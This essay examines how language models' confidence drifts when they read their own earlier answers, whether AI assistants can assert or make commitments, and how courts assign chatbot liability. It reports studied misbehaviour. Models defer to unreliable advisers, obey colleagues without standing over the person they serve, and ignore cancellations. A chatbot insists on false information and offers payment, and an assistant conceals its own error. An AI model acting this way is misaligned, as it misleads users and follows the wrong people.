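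In a single run, however, the share of right balls wanders from 60% at first and then settles, because one extra ball makes a noticeable difference among ten and hardly any among a thousand. The share it settles at follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The wrong answer ends up ahead in about 25% of runs (exactly 130/512). Anyone who saw only the later part of such a run would find a steady preference for the wrong answer, although it came only from a few unlucky early draws.

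How often the wrong answer ends up ahead depends on how much each answer counts. With 60 right balls and 40 wrong ones at the start, one extra ball barely changes the odds, and the wrong answer ends up ahead only about 2% of the time. With three right and two wrong, it ends up ahead 31% of the time.

| How the assistant reaches later answers | Average share right | Variance over ten answers | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that the wrong answer leads in the long run |
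|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time | 60% | 0.024 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Urn with six and four balls | 60% | 0.044 | 3.3% | 25% |
| Keeping the first answer | 60% | 0.24 | 60% | 40% |

### Answering the same question repeatedly

The average in the urn stays constant because the urn satisfies the martingale condition, which Chen and colleagues' slot-machine models did not satisfy. Under this condition, a language model that reads its own answers may become more confident in one run and less confident in another, but its probabilities must not change on average.

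Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why this matters with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the other 50, to help the company decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions change on average as it reads the results it has just invented, it is creating knowledge out of nothing, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

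In one test, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 results from a biased coin and let them continue the series. When the models added 25 results, most of them stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. When they added 100, more of them drifted outside it. Falck and colleagues point out that even a small risk of drifting at each step builds up over a long run. A 1% risk per step, for instance, becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 steps. The models they tested, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old, and continuing a series of coin flips is not much like answering a question about software.

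Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer one question a hundred times in a single list, drawing each answer letter from its own probabilities and ignoring the letters before it, though these remained in its context. They generated many such lists and averaged the model's probabilities at each position.

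The averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early drift violates the martingale condition. The later stability is only part of what the condition requires, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and it reveals little about any single list. In the urn, the average stays at 60% while a quarter of the runs come to favour the wrong answer. An assistant that keeps its first answer also satisfies the condition, as the overconfident model with the two boxes does, because its certainties average out to 60%. The martingale test can therefore show that reading its own answers pushes a model in a predictable direction, but a model whose errors all occur together could still pass it.

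Kim and colleagues largely removed the drift by starting the list with a few "seed" answers, obtained by asking the model the question in the usual way. Their explanation, offered only as an intuition, is that a list of past answers gives the model evidence of how sure it is, since five identical letters suggest a firmer answer than a mixture does.

The seeds also made a large difference to accuracy. Kim and colleagues treated the most common answer across the long lists as the model's settled answer. On a test of common sense, Llama's settled answer was right for only 50% of questions without seeds, 74% with one seed and 78% with five. Llama was also right for 78% when they asked it each question once. Without seeds, then, the stability of an answer was no sign that it was correct. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed a similar pattern, rising from 56% without seeds to 75% with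 five.

This is the only result here in which the model made more errors on average when it read earlier answers while answering, and it is hard to attribute the extra errors to the reading. Kim and colleagues' unusual instruction asked for a hundred letters that looked like random draws and gave example lists, which may well have disrupted the model before it wrote any answers. With the same instruction, the model was *more* accurate when it read an answer it had given under normal conditions.

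They also trained the models to make their next answer match the one they would give several steps later, which reduced the drift further. This training does not use the correct answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that it stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

### Seeing its own answer

In an ordinary conversation, the assistant gives one answer rather than a hundred random ones. That answer stays in view, and something may later give the assistant reason to reconsider it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied this situation by hiding the first answer in half of the trials. This would be difficult to do with people, because they remember what they said.

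The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. On the second turn, the model saw either its original answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice that supposedly came from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out, and the prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as one of six values from 50% to 100%. The model then gave a final answer. Because the adviser was invented, the researchers could combine these features freely, which gave 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 versions of each question.

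Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

The trials without advice come closest to the engineer's ten decisions. With the first answer hidden, the model was in effect answering the same question again, so any change came from sampling or from the slightly different wording. The averages imply that the model changed its answer about 12% of the time. With the answer visible, it never did. GPT-4o, which got a harder version of the questions, changed its answer 35.2% of the time when it was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. Seeing the first answer thus made the models repeat it almost every time, although the prompt said that they could change it.

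The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it first chose, rescaled to match how often it was right. Without advice, the model had no new information, so an ideal reasoner's confidence would not have changed. Gemma's confidence was on average 0.001 above this ideal when its answer was hidden and 0.21 above it when its answer was visible. Seeing their answers raised confidence by 0.20 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and by 0.14 for GPT-4o.

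### Other explanations

A model that copied its earlier answer without looking at the question again would also rarely change its mind. To test for this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the easy task of saying which of two numbers was even, and in some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it must have been reading the question. Copying could still play a part on hard questions, where the model has much less evidence to weigh against the answer it is shown. Even on this easy task, it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

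Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the context than to what they learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes into the prompt, so the answer and the information needed to check it were both in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was shown, in 17.2% of trials compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

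The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. If Gemma were treating answers as evidence, we would expect nearly the reverse, because another model's answer is a second opinion that might deserve some weight, while Gemma's own earlier answer adds little or no new information.

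### What the extra confidence costs

An assistant can keep an answer without becoming more confident in it. If it keeps its first answer, its errors are necessarily correlated, and Gemma and GPT-4o almost always kept a visible answer when they received no advice. But an assistant could use its first answer in all ten places while still thinking it only 60% likely to be right. The evidence that models gain unwarranted confidence comes entirely from experiments.

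Unearned confidence can in turn lead to more errors on average, once better information arrives. Suppose the assistant is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions on compatibility and is 60% confident in each of its answers. One of the engineer's colleagues is right 80% of the time, makes errors independently of the assistant, and disagrees with it. The probability that the assistant is right is then

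(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

so it should give way. If seeing its own answer had raised its confidence by 0.21, to 0.81, the same calculation would give about 52%, and it would stand its ground. An assistant that always stood its ground against this colleague would be right 60% of the time, and one that always gave way would be right 80% of the time.

Disagreement often had the opposite effect on the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested. When Gemma couldn't see its own answer, it lowered its confidence after disagreeing advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. After agreeing advice, it raised its confidence by about the right amount, 1.095 times the Bayesian change. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, and it should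 keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and it would switch.

Gemma deferred even to advice that was no better than a coin flip. When its own answer was hidden and an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with that answer, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

When the answer was visible, the two faults partly cancelled out. Faced with disagreement, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident by 0.30 if its answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.086 if it was visible. With the answer visible, the larger Gemma's confidence was off by only 0.007, while GPT-4o was still underconfident by 0.25. Hiding a model's earlier answers to prevent unearned confidence could therefore make the assistant give in too easily to objections. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make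 models too deferential, but they did not test this.

### Newer tests

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar effect in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers showed each model a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct, varying only whether the answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's.

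All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied a good deal between models. On stated percentages, it was only one or two points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 for Qwen3 30B.

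The researchers presented all four options in this way, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would never have given many of them. It therefore seems that an answer in the model's turn can raise its confidence even when somebody else put it there. Moving the answer into the user's turn brought the models' confidence closer to how often the answers were correct, which suggests that they were overconfident in "their" answers and not merely underconfident in the user's.

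In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), "commitment" means a model's willingness to let a user see its answer. The models, including Gemma 4 31B, first answered a question and stated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know".

A useful measure of confidence should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence was higher for the right answer only 51–68% of the time, depending on the model, the test and the scale. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities of the answer tokens were higher for the right answer 62–80% of the time. But stated confidence was considerably better than those probabilities at predicting which answers the model would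 later decline to give. Kumaran found the same pattern in four models that reason first, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

In other recent studies too, a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models were right on about 75% of 24,500 answers, and their average stated confidence was 99.5% for the right ones and 97.2% for the wrong ones. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, reports that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence hardly changed. So if the engineer asks her assistant how sure it is about Python 3.9, she may learn more about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the library works.

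None of these newer experiments repeats the comparison between a hidden and a visible answer, and none uses the strongest models of late 2026. For reasoning models, the best evidence from that comparison is still Kumaran and colleagues' test of o1-preview, which used 150 questions per condition. The model changed its answer in 42.6% of trials when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. We don't know whether current assistants gain as much confidence from their own answers.

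### As the conversation grows

After an hour's work, the assistant's context contains far more than one earlier answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them an activity that filled the context, and then asked the same questions again. In some experiments, two models debated a moral dilemma or a borderline request for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political author, or researched a topic on the web.

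GPT-5 gave a different answer to 54.7% of questions after a debate and to 72.7% after a persuader gave it facts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading. Web research had less effect, changing between 1.7% and 10.8% of answers across six models. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. These choices changed too, though not always by the same amount. After a debate, GPT-5 switched sides on 40.6% of these tasks.

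Some of these changes may be sampling noise, since the main results do not include a comparison in which the researchers asked again without adding anything. If an assistant gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two fresh answers will differ 48% of the time even though its view has not changed. Even an 84–16 split would produce changes about 27% of the time, as often as Grok 4 changed its answer after reading. On a question with two possible answers, fresh samples cannot differ more than half the time on average, so noise alone cannot explain GPT-5's 72.7%, but it could explain much of the 54.7%.

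*Not All Flips Are Conformity* shows how much such a baseline can matter. It counted 1,923 cases in which a model changed its answer on reflection, and 960 in which a model kept its answer on reflection and changed it only after learning what other models had answered. A study that only compared answers before and after a group discussion could have attributed all of these changes to the group.

Noise is less likely to explain the direction of the changes in Geng and colleagues' reading experiments. The models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of whatever they had read, whereas new samples from an unchanged distribution would show no such tendency. Removing the sentences most closely related to a question did not consistently reduce the effect, so the models were probably responding to the general character of the text as well as to particular arguments.

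Initially uncertain answers are probably the easiest to change. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) followed models through several rounds of persuasion and found that those with lower initial confidence were more likely to change their answers. Their confidence fell from round to round before the answer changed.

A growing context could therefore act somewhat like the urn. Two conversations that start with the same question may diverge because of a few early draws, and each then accumulates text that supports its own answer. Geng and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this but do not establish it, because they mix the model's own words with those of an opponent or an author. Isolating the effect would require starting many conversations from the same point, varying only the model's first answer, and measuring how far apart they are an hour later.

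The engineer can protect herself against some of this by asking a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions such a technique, called Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy evaluates a decision before it sees any context that might bias it. A copy that reads only the question about Python 3.9 can't gain confidence from the assistant's earlier answer. But it also can't take account of a test installation that failed half an hour ago, unless the question includes the result.

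## Whether a system without lasting beliefs can be committed

After the installation fails, the engineer tells her AI assistant that it owes her a correction. A colleague objects that a program cannot owe anyone anything. He could defend this by arguing that language models cannot assert anything, that they don't take part in the practice of holding one another to account, or that there is no lasting agent for a commitment to bind.

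### Speaking without belief or respect

The simplest argument that models cannot assert has two premises:

1. To assert something is to decide to say it, and what one says either matches one's beliefs or fails to.
2. A language model makes no decisions and has no beliefs.

Conclusion: A model cannot assert anything, so it never takes on the commitments that come with asserting.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The second is doubtful, since capable models often behave as if they had a definite degree of belief. But in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks the argument is weak even if both premises are true. Someone who believes in machine assertion can give up the word "assertion" and say that models make "quasi-assertions", which pass on information in the same way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement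 should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn about a gate change equally well from either.

Almotahari nevertheless agrees that models cannot assert, for a different reason:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, which is a disposition to give the listener's goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
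2. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.

Conclusion: Present-day models cannot make assertions.

An ethical principle supports the second premise. If two people share a project and one takes the other's goals into account, the other ought to do the same, or else he is "mooching". So if the assistant had discursive respect for the engineer, she would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, and concludes that they have none for us. On this view, an assistant may be more like a reliable clock, which people can learn the time from even though it makes no promise to them.

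One could dispute this argument's second premise. An assistant that asks which server the engineer means, and leaves out details she doesn't need, at least appears to give her goal some weight. If that is discursive respect, perhaps she owes the assistant some consideration in return. But perhaps people owe reciprocity only to those they can treat unfairly.

A larger problem is that the conclusion may not matter much for commitment. By Almotahari's premises, a con man who is incapable of caring whether anyone else gets things right cannot assert anything. But if he tells a buyer that a car has had only one previous owner, she can hold him to it. Almotahari follows a tradition on which uncooperative speech is possible only because most speech is cooperative, so the con man's speech may depend on other people's honesty. The assistant's may too, since its users trust its sentences partly because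 they are used to cooperative speakers.

Whether models can assert also depends on what assertion is. Cappelen and Dever point out that representing something as true may not amount to taking a stand on it, as when someone imagines a red apple without judging that any apple is red. They sort theories of assertion into four families, according to whether they define assertion by its causes, its effects, the norms that govern it or the commitments that accompany it.

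Williams's theory belongs to the first family, and models may well fail its test. Theories based on effects are much easier to satisfy, as the airport loudspeaker shows. A prominent theory based on norms holds that a speaker must assert only what she knows. The assistant had a credence of 0.6 that the library supports Python 3.9, so it did not know this, and its answer would break the rule. But people who break the rule still make assertions, so the theory excludes the assistant only if the rule does not apply to it. For the fourth family, Cappelen and Dever quote John MacFarlane's proposal that asserting something commits one to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. This proposal cannot settle whether a model can have commitments, because it defines assertion in terms of commitment.

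Cappelen and Dever leave the application to AI for future research. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category, and Dever sympathizes with the view that predicating a property of something is already taking a stand. They predict that existing theories will prove too closely tailored to humans and that philosophers will have to generalize them.

### Keeping score

The theories based on norms and commitments again raise the question of whether a model can be subject to norms. Brandom approaches this question through what he calls *scorekeeping*, in which each person in a conversation keeps track of what every speaker is committed to and which of those commitments the speaker is entitled to.

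For Brandom, to undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute the commitment to you. When the assistant writes that the library supports Python 3.9, the engineer treats the assistant as committed to that claim and to whatever she thinks follows from it. At first she also treats the assistant as entitled to the claim. If she then finds a release note that lists Python 3.10 as the minimum, she stops treating it as entitled to the claim, but still treats it as committed until it withdraws the claim. A colleague who has not seen the release note will still treat the assistant as both committed and entitled.

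Several authors think that models cannot have a place in this game. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only those who take part in a practice of holding one another to account can have commitments.
2. Taking part requires being able to bear the consequences when one's statements fail.
3. A language model cannot bear consequences.

Conclusion: A language model cannot have commitments.

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A program trained on captioned photographs conforms if it writes "tiger" where people would. A person who calls an animal a tiger treats "tiger" as what one *ought* to call it. If a friend objects that it is a leopard, the two can discuss whether it has stripes or spots, or whose authority settles the matter. Children learn to talk partly through such corrections, and Schlangen cites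 a finding that about half of infants' attempts in their first verbal phase led to some kind of repair.

Schlangen was writing about models such as GPT-3, and current assistants do much of what he found missing. When the engineer objects, her assistant can cite the documentation, ask which version she has installed, or concede the point. However, these abilities do not resolve his other objection. He holds that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it commits itself to, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility.

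The philosopher Reto Gubelmann has argued that training on human feedback brings models into norm-governed practices. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that people's use of models within these practices does not make the models participants. A reward during training adjusts the model's weights, but the model does not understand the reward as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. They conclude that responsibility for the output lies entirely with the people who design, operate and use the system.

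Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a conversation with a model is always normatively one-sided, because only people judge whether an output is correct and answer for it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. More capable models make this easier to forget but do not change it. For Fenoglio, having a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and a system's behaviour, however impressive, cannot show that it is in one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

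These authors rely on Brandom to different degrees, but his theory also supplies the main reply to them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think the theory suits language models because it puts public norms before mental content, so one can apply it without deciding whether models have intentions. Hamblin's commitment store is also public, so the con man who lies about the car's history is as committed to his statement as an honest seller would be. If a liar can be committed to a statement without believing it, a lack of belief is not enough to free a model from commitment either.

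The comparison with the liar has a weakness, because the buyer can take the liar to court. Brandom does allow for milder sanctions, in which a person who breaks a norm loses only some permission or standing. The engineer can impose one on her assistant by refusing to accept its further claims about compatibility unless it quotes the documentation. But the sanction lasts only as long as the conversation, and it is not clear that the assistant loses anything by it, whereas a colleague whom nobody believes any more has a reason to be more careful next time.

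Sanctions motivate speakers to keep their commitments and can compensate people whom a speaker has let down. An assistant that withdraws false claims when challenged may not need that motivation, whatever makes it behave that way. The engineer can therefore hold the assistant, unlike a printer, to its claim about Python in the way that matters most to her, by getting either good grounds for the claim or a withdrawal.

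This reply is harder to apply to promises. If the assistant never sends the report and the engineer loses a client as a result, admitting the failure will not make up for her loss. Scorekeeping can explain why she is entitled to complain, but the assistant has no money, so someone else would have to compensate her.

### Nobody left to bind

The third way to defend the colleague's objection concerns time:

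1. A commitment binds only the agent who made it.
2. Nothing that made the assistant's earlier statement survives as an agent into later turns.

Conclusion: By the time the engineer comes back, there is nobody for the commitment to bind.

The process that generated the reply belonged to this conversation alone, but it ended when the reply was complete. The model's weights survive, but every conversation shares them. They produce the answer that Python 3.9 works in some conversations and the opposite answer in others, so they would be committed to a contradiction. The conversation is a better candidate for holding the commitment, because it contains only what this engineer's assistant told her. But a user can copy a conversation and continue it in two directions, and a service can pass it to another model.

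One reply is that people may be in a similar position. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what a person ought to believe or intend now depends only on her present state of mind. On this view, her beliefs about her own past opinions should count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's opinions. Hedden argues for it partly from puzzles about duplication. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds an exact copy of her in each of two cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman. Hedden thinks the copies should not have to settle that dispute to know what it is rational for them to believe.

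On this view, a past self has no special authority over anyone. The woman who finds a gate code in her own handwriting should trust it as much as she would trust a note from an equally well-informed stranger. The assistant should likewise treat its earlier answer as one more source. If the engineer copies the conversation, the assistant in each copy can do this without deciding which of them gave the answer.

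Not everyone will accept this about people. On Bratman's account, a settled plan has some weight of its own until there is reason to reconsider it. Hedden would want a present reason for keeping the table name "orders", and the assistant has one, since the existing code uses that name. The two accounts differ when the assistant has just announced the name and nothing depends on it yet.

Hedden's theory is also about rationality, so it does not cover what people owe one another. A programmer who told a colleague yesterday that the library supports 3.9 may rationally change her mind today, but she still has to tell him. And if she promised him a report, most people would say she owes it because she is the one who promised it. Hedden's theory weakens the objection that models are irrational to disregard their past selves, or uniquely unable to follow them, but it does not show that anyone owes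 the engineer her report.

In any case, the argument's first premise is false for organisations. If an airline clerk promises a refund and then resigns, the airline may still have to pay it. If two clerks tell two customers different things, there is no paradox, since the airline can be answerable to each customer for what its clerk told them. Engineers who received opposite answers about Python could have similar claims against whoever runs the assistant.

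### The company behind the assistant

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows how such a claim can work. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

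Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, since customers had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

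Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision has limited authority. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, did not explain why it should escape liability or supply the contract terms it relied on. The airline also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not address random sampling.

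More importantly, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement, whereas a promise entitles him to what the other party promised.

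A later Chinese case involved something much closer to a promise. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*. The court dismissed his claims in January 2026, and the judgment is final. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the court did not regard AI as a legal subject or as able to act as the provider's agent, so the offer did not express the provider's intention or bind the provider.

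The two decisions are less opposed than they look, because both make the company's liability for false information depend on fault, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. They leave room for disagreement about promises. The Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests that in the United States, *apparent authority* could bind a business to what its chatbot promises. This doctrine depends on whether the business led a reasonable customer to believe that the chatbot could make such promises. It is more likely to apply to a chatbot that offers a refund on an airline's own website than to one that offers to pay 100,000 yuan in the middle of an argument.

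Other recent law also points to the company as the responsible party. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for AI-generated search summaries that falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries used their own words, they made claims that appeared in no source, and their victims would otherwise have had no remedy. The order is a preliminary injunction. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly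 at fault.

One reason to hold the company answerable for a sampled answer is that it can test how much its assistant's answers vary, while the engineer sees only one. Before selling the assistant, the company can ask it thousands of questions, many times each. If it finds that answers about compatibility often split sixty to forty, it can make the assistant express doubt or look things up. Failing to do so might count as a lack of reasonable care, though a prominent warning to check the assistant's answers could make it harder for the engineer to show that she reasonably relied on the answer she got.

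However, the company's responsibility does not give her everything she would want from a commitment. If her own employer built and runs the assistant, there is no outside company to complain to. Even when there is one, compensation months later will not help her learn that the claim about Python was wrong before she installs the library, or keep the assistant from changing the table's name halfway through the code.

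### What each view implies for the engineer

The table applies the main positions to the assistant's three sentences. Some entries extend a view to a case that its author does not discuss.

| Position | "The library supports Python 3.9" | "I'll call the table orders" | "I'll send you the report when the tests pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion requires respect for the listener (Almotahari) | Not an assertion, though she may learn from it as she would from a clock | Outside the argument, which concerns assertion | The assistant cannot give its word |
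| Models are tools within human practices (Fenoglio; Floridi and colleagues) | People assess it and answer for using it | A suggestion for her to accept or reject | No promise by the assistant; any duty falls on people |
| The deploying organisation answers (Schlangen; for false information, the Civil Resolution Tribunal) | The company may owe damages if it was careless and she reasonably relied on the claim | Rarely matters, unless faulty code causes a loss | Unsettled: the Hangzhou court's reasoning suggests no, apparent authority possibly yes |
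| Commitment is a public status (Hamblin; Brandom, if his account extends to models) | The assistant must defend it or withdraw it | It must keep its later statements about the table consistent, or openly change the name | It owes her the report until she releases it |
| Past selves have no special authority (Hedden) | One more piece of testimony, worth only what it adds to present evidence | Keep the name if there is reason to now | Any duty must come from what she is owed, not from a rational duty to follow a past self |

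Suppose the assistant reads the release notes, finds that its answer was wrong, and carries on without mentioning it. The assistant has failed the engineer if commitment is a public status that models can have, but if models are only tools, its makers have supplied one that conceals its errors. Either way, she needs an assistant that corrects its earlier statements without being asked.

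## Promises kept by a written record

The assistant also told the engineer that it would send her a report when the tests passed. Her colleague may doubt that a program without lasting intentions can keep a promise until then. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which programs from different companies interact, explain promises without appealing to lasting intentions. One company usually can't inspect the intentions of another company's program, so these researchers treat a promise as a public record of who owes what to whom, and on what condition.

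### What the record contains

The computer scientist Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, and p is what the debtor has to bring about. G is the group whose rules apply to both of them and which settles their disputes. Later versions, such as the one in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, state the condition separately from what the debtor owes. Leaving out the group, the assistant's promise becomes

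C(assistant, engineer, the tests pass, the engineer has the report)

While the tests are running, the promise is conditional. Once they pass, the report is due, and sending it satisfies the promise. If the engineer scraps the tests, so that they can never pass, the promise expires. Singh lists six things that can be done to a commitment:

| Operation | Who can perform it | With the engineer's report |
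|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The assistant writes that it will send the report |
| Discharge | The debtor | It sends the report |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | It tells her that it will not send the report |
| Release | The creditor or the group | She writes "never mind the report" |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another program takes over the task |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorized, or the group | She transfers her claim to a colleague |

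Cancelling and releasing both end the promise, but only a release excuses the debtor. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh allows debtors to cancel whenever they like and leaves the group to decide whether to penalize them. If a merchant cancels an order and refunds the customer because a tsunami destroyed his factory, an online marketplace might not penalize him, but it might ban him if he cancels because he can now get a higher price.

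The record of the promise to the engineer doesn't mention beliefs, so the assistant is a debtor whatever it intends, like the builder who never meant to finish by Friday. Singh adds that a breach is just as public. If a friend promises a lift to the airport and forgets, we can tell that he has broken his promise without knowing what he was thinking. The record doesn't mention probabilities either, so it would be the same whether the assistant would have offered the report on six draws out of ten or on all of them.

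### Who may cancel a promise

Suppose that, before the tests finish, someone writes in the project's shared channel, "Don't bother with that report." *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses *standing* to mean the power to release an assistant from a particular promise. The engineer has standing, and so does anyone she has named to decide for her or anyone authorized by the policy of the organisation running the assistant. Outranking her does not by itself give her manager standing. If a colleague says that she no longer wants the report, the assistant should ask her. If he says that the report can't be produced, he needs no standing, because he is making a factual claim, but the assistant should check it.

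Wei and colleagues tested six models in 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company's chat channel. A team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition held, such as order 12 monitor arms when a supplier's quote arrived, and the assistant promised to do it. Some unrelated messages followed, and in most versions someone then cancelled the request. Later, an automatic notice announced that the condition held. The researchers varied who cancelled and how, how long the assistant had to wait, and whether its instructions included a policy on cancellations.

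The researchers, rather than the models, supplied these promises, using the same words in every condition so that any difference in behaviour came from what happened afterwards. On Singh's account, an agent becomes a debtor only through its own communications, so it is doubtful that the models had promised anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a comparable case, in which someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep promises nothing.

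The team member in the channel could not have told an inserted promise from one the model had sampled. The experiment tests whether a model keeps a promise it finds on record, whether or not the model wrote it. When nobody cancelled and there was no policy, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B carried out the inserted promise in 92% of runs. Wei and colleagues did not compare this with promises the models had written themselves, so we don't know whether the models would have kept those more often.

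Two opposite errors were common. In runs without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of cases after the creditor, the person it had made the promise to, cancelled directly. It often acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few messages later when the condition was announced. Qwen3.8-27B never acted after a direct cancellation, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague without standing told it to. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did the same in 83% of runs, and both models obeyed the creditor's manager even more often.

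The models would have dropped some of these promises anyway. Qwen3.8-27B dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17%, partly because in one task the assistant was told to post an announcement but wasn't given the text. Several models reasonably asked for the text and never got it. Even so, what a colleague said had a large effect on both models.

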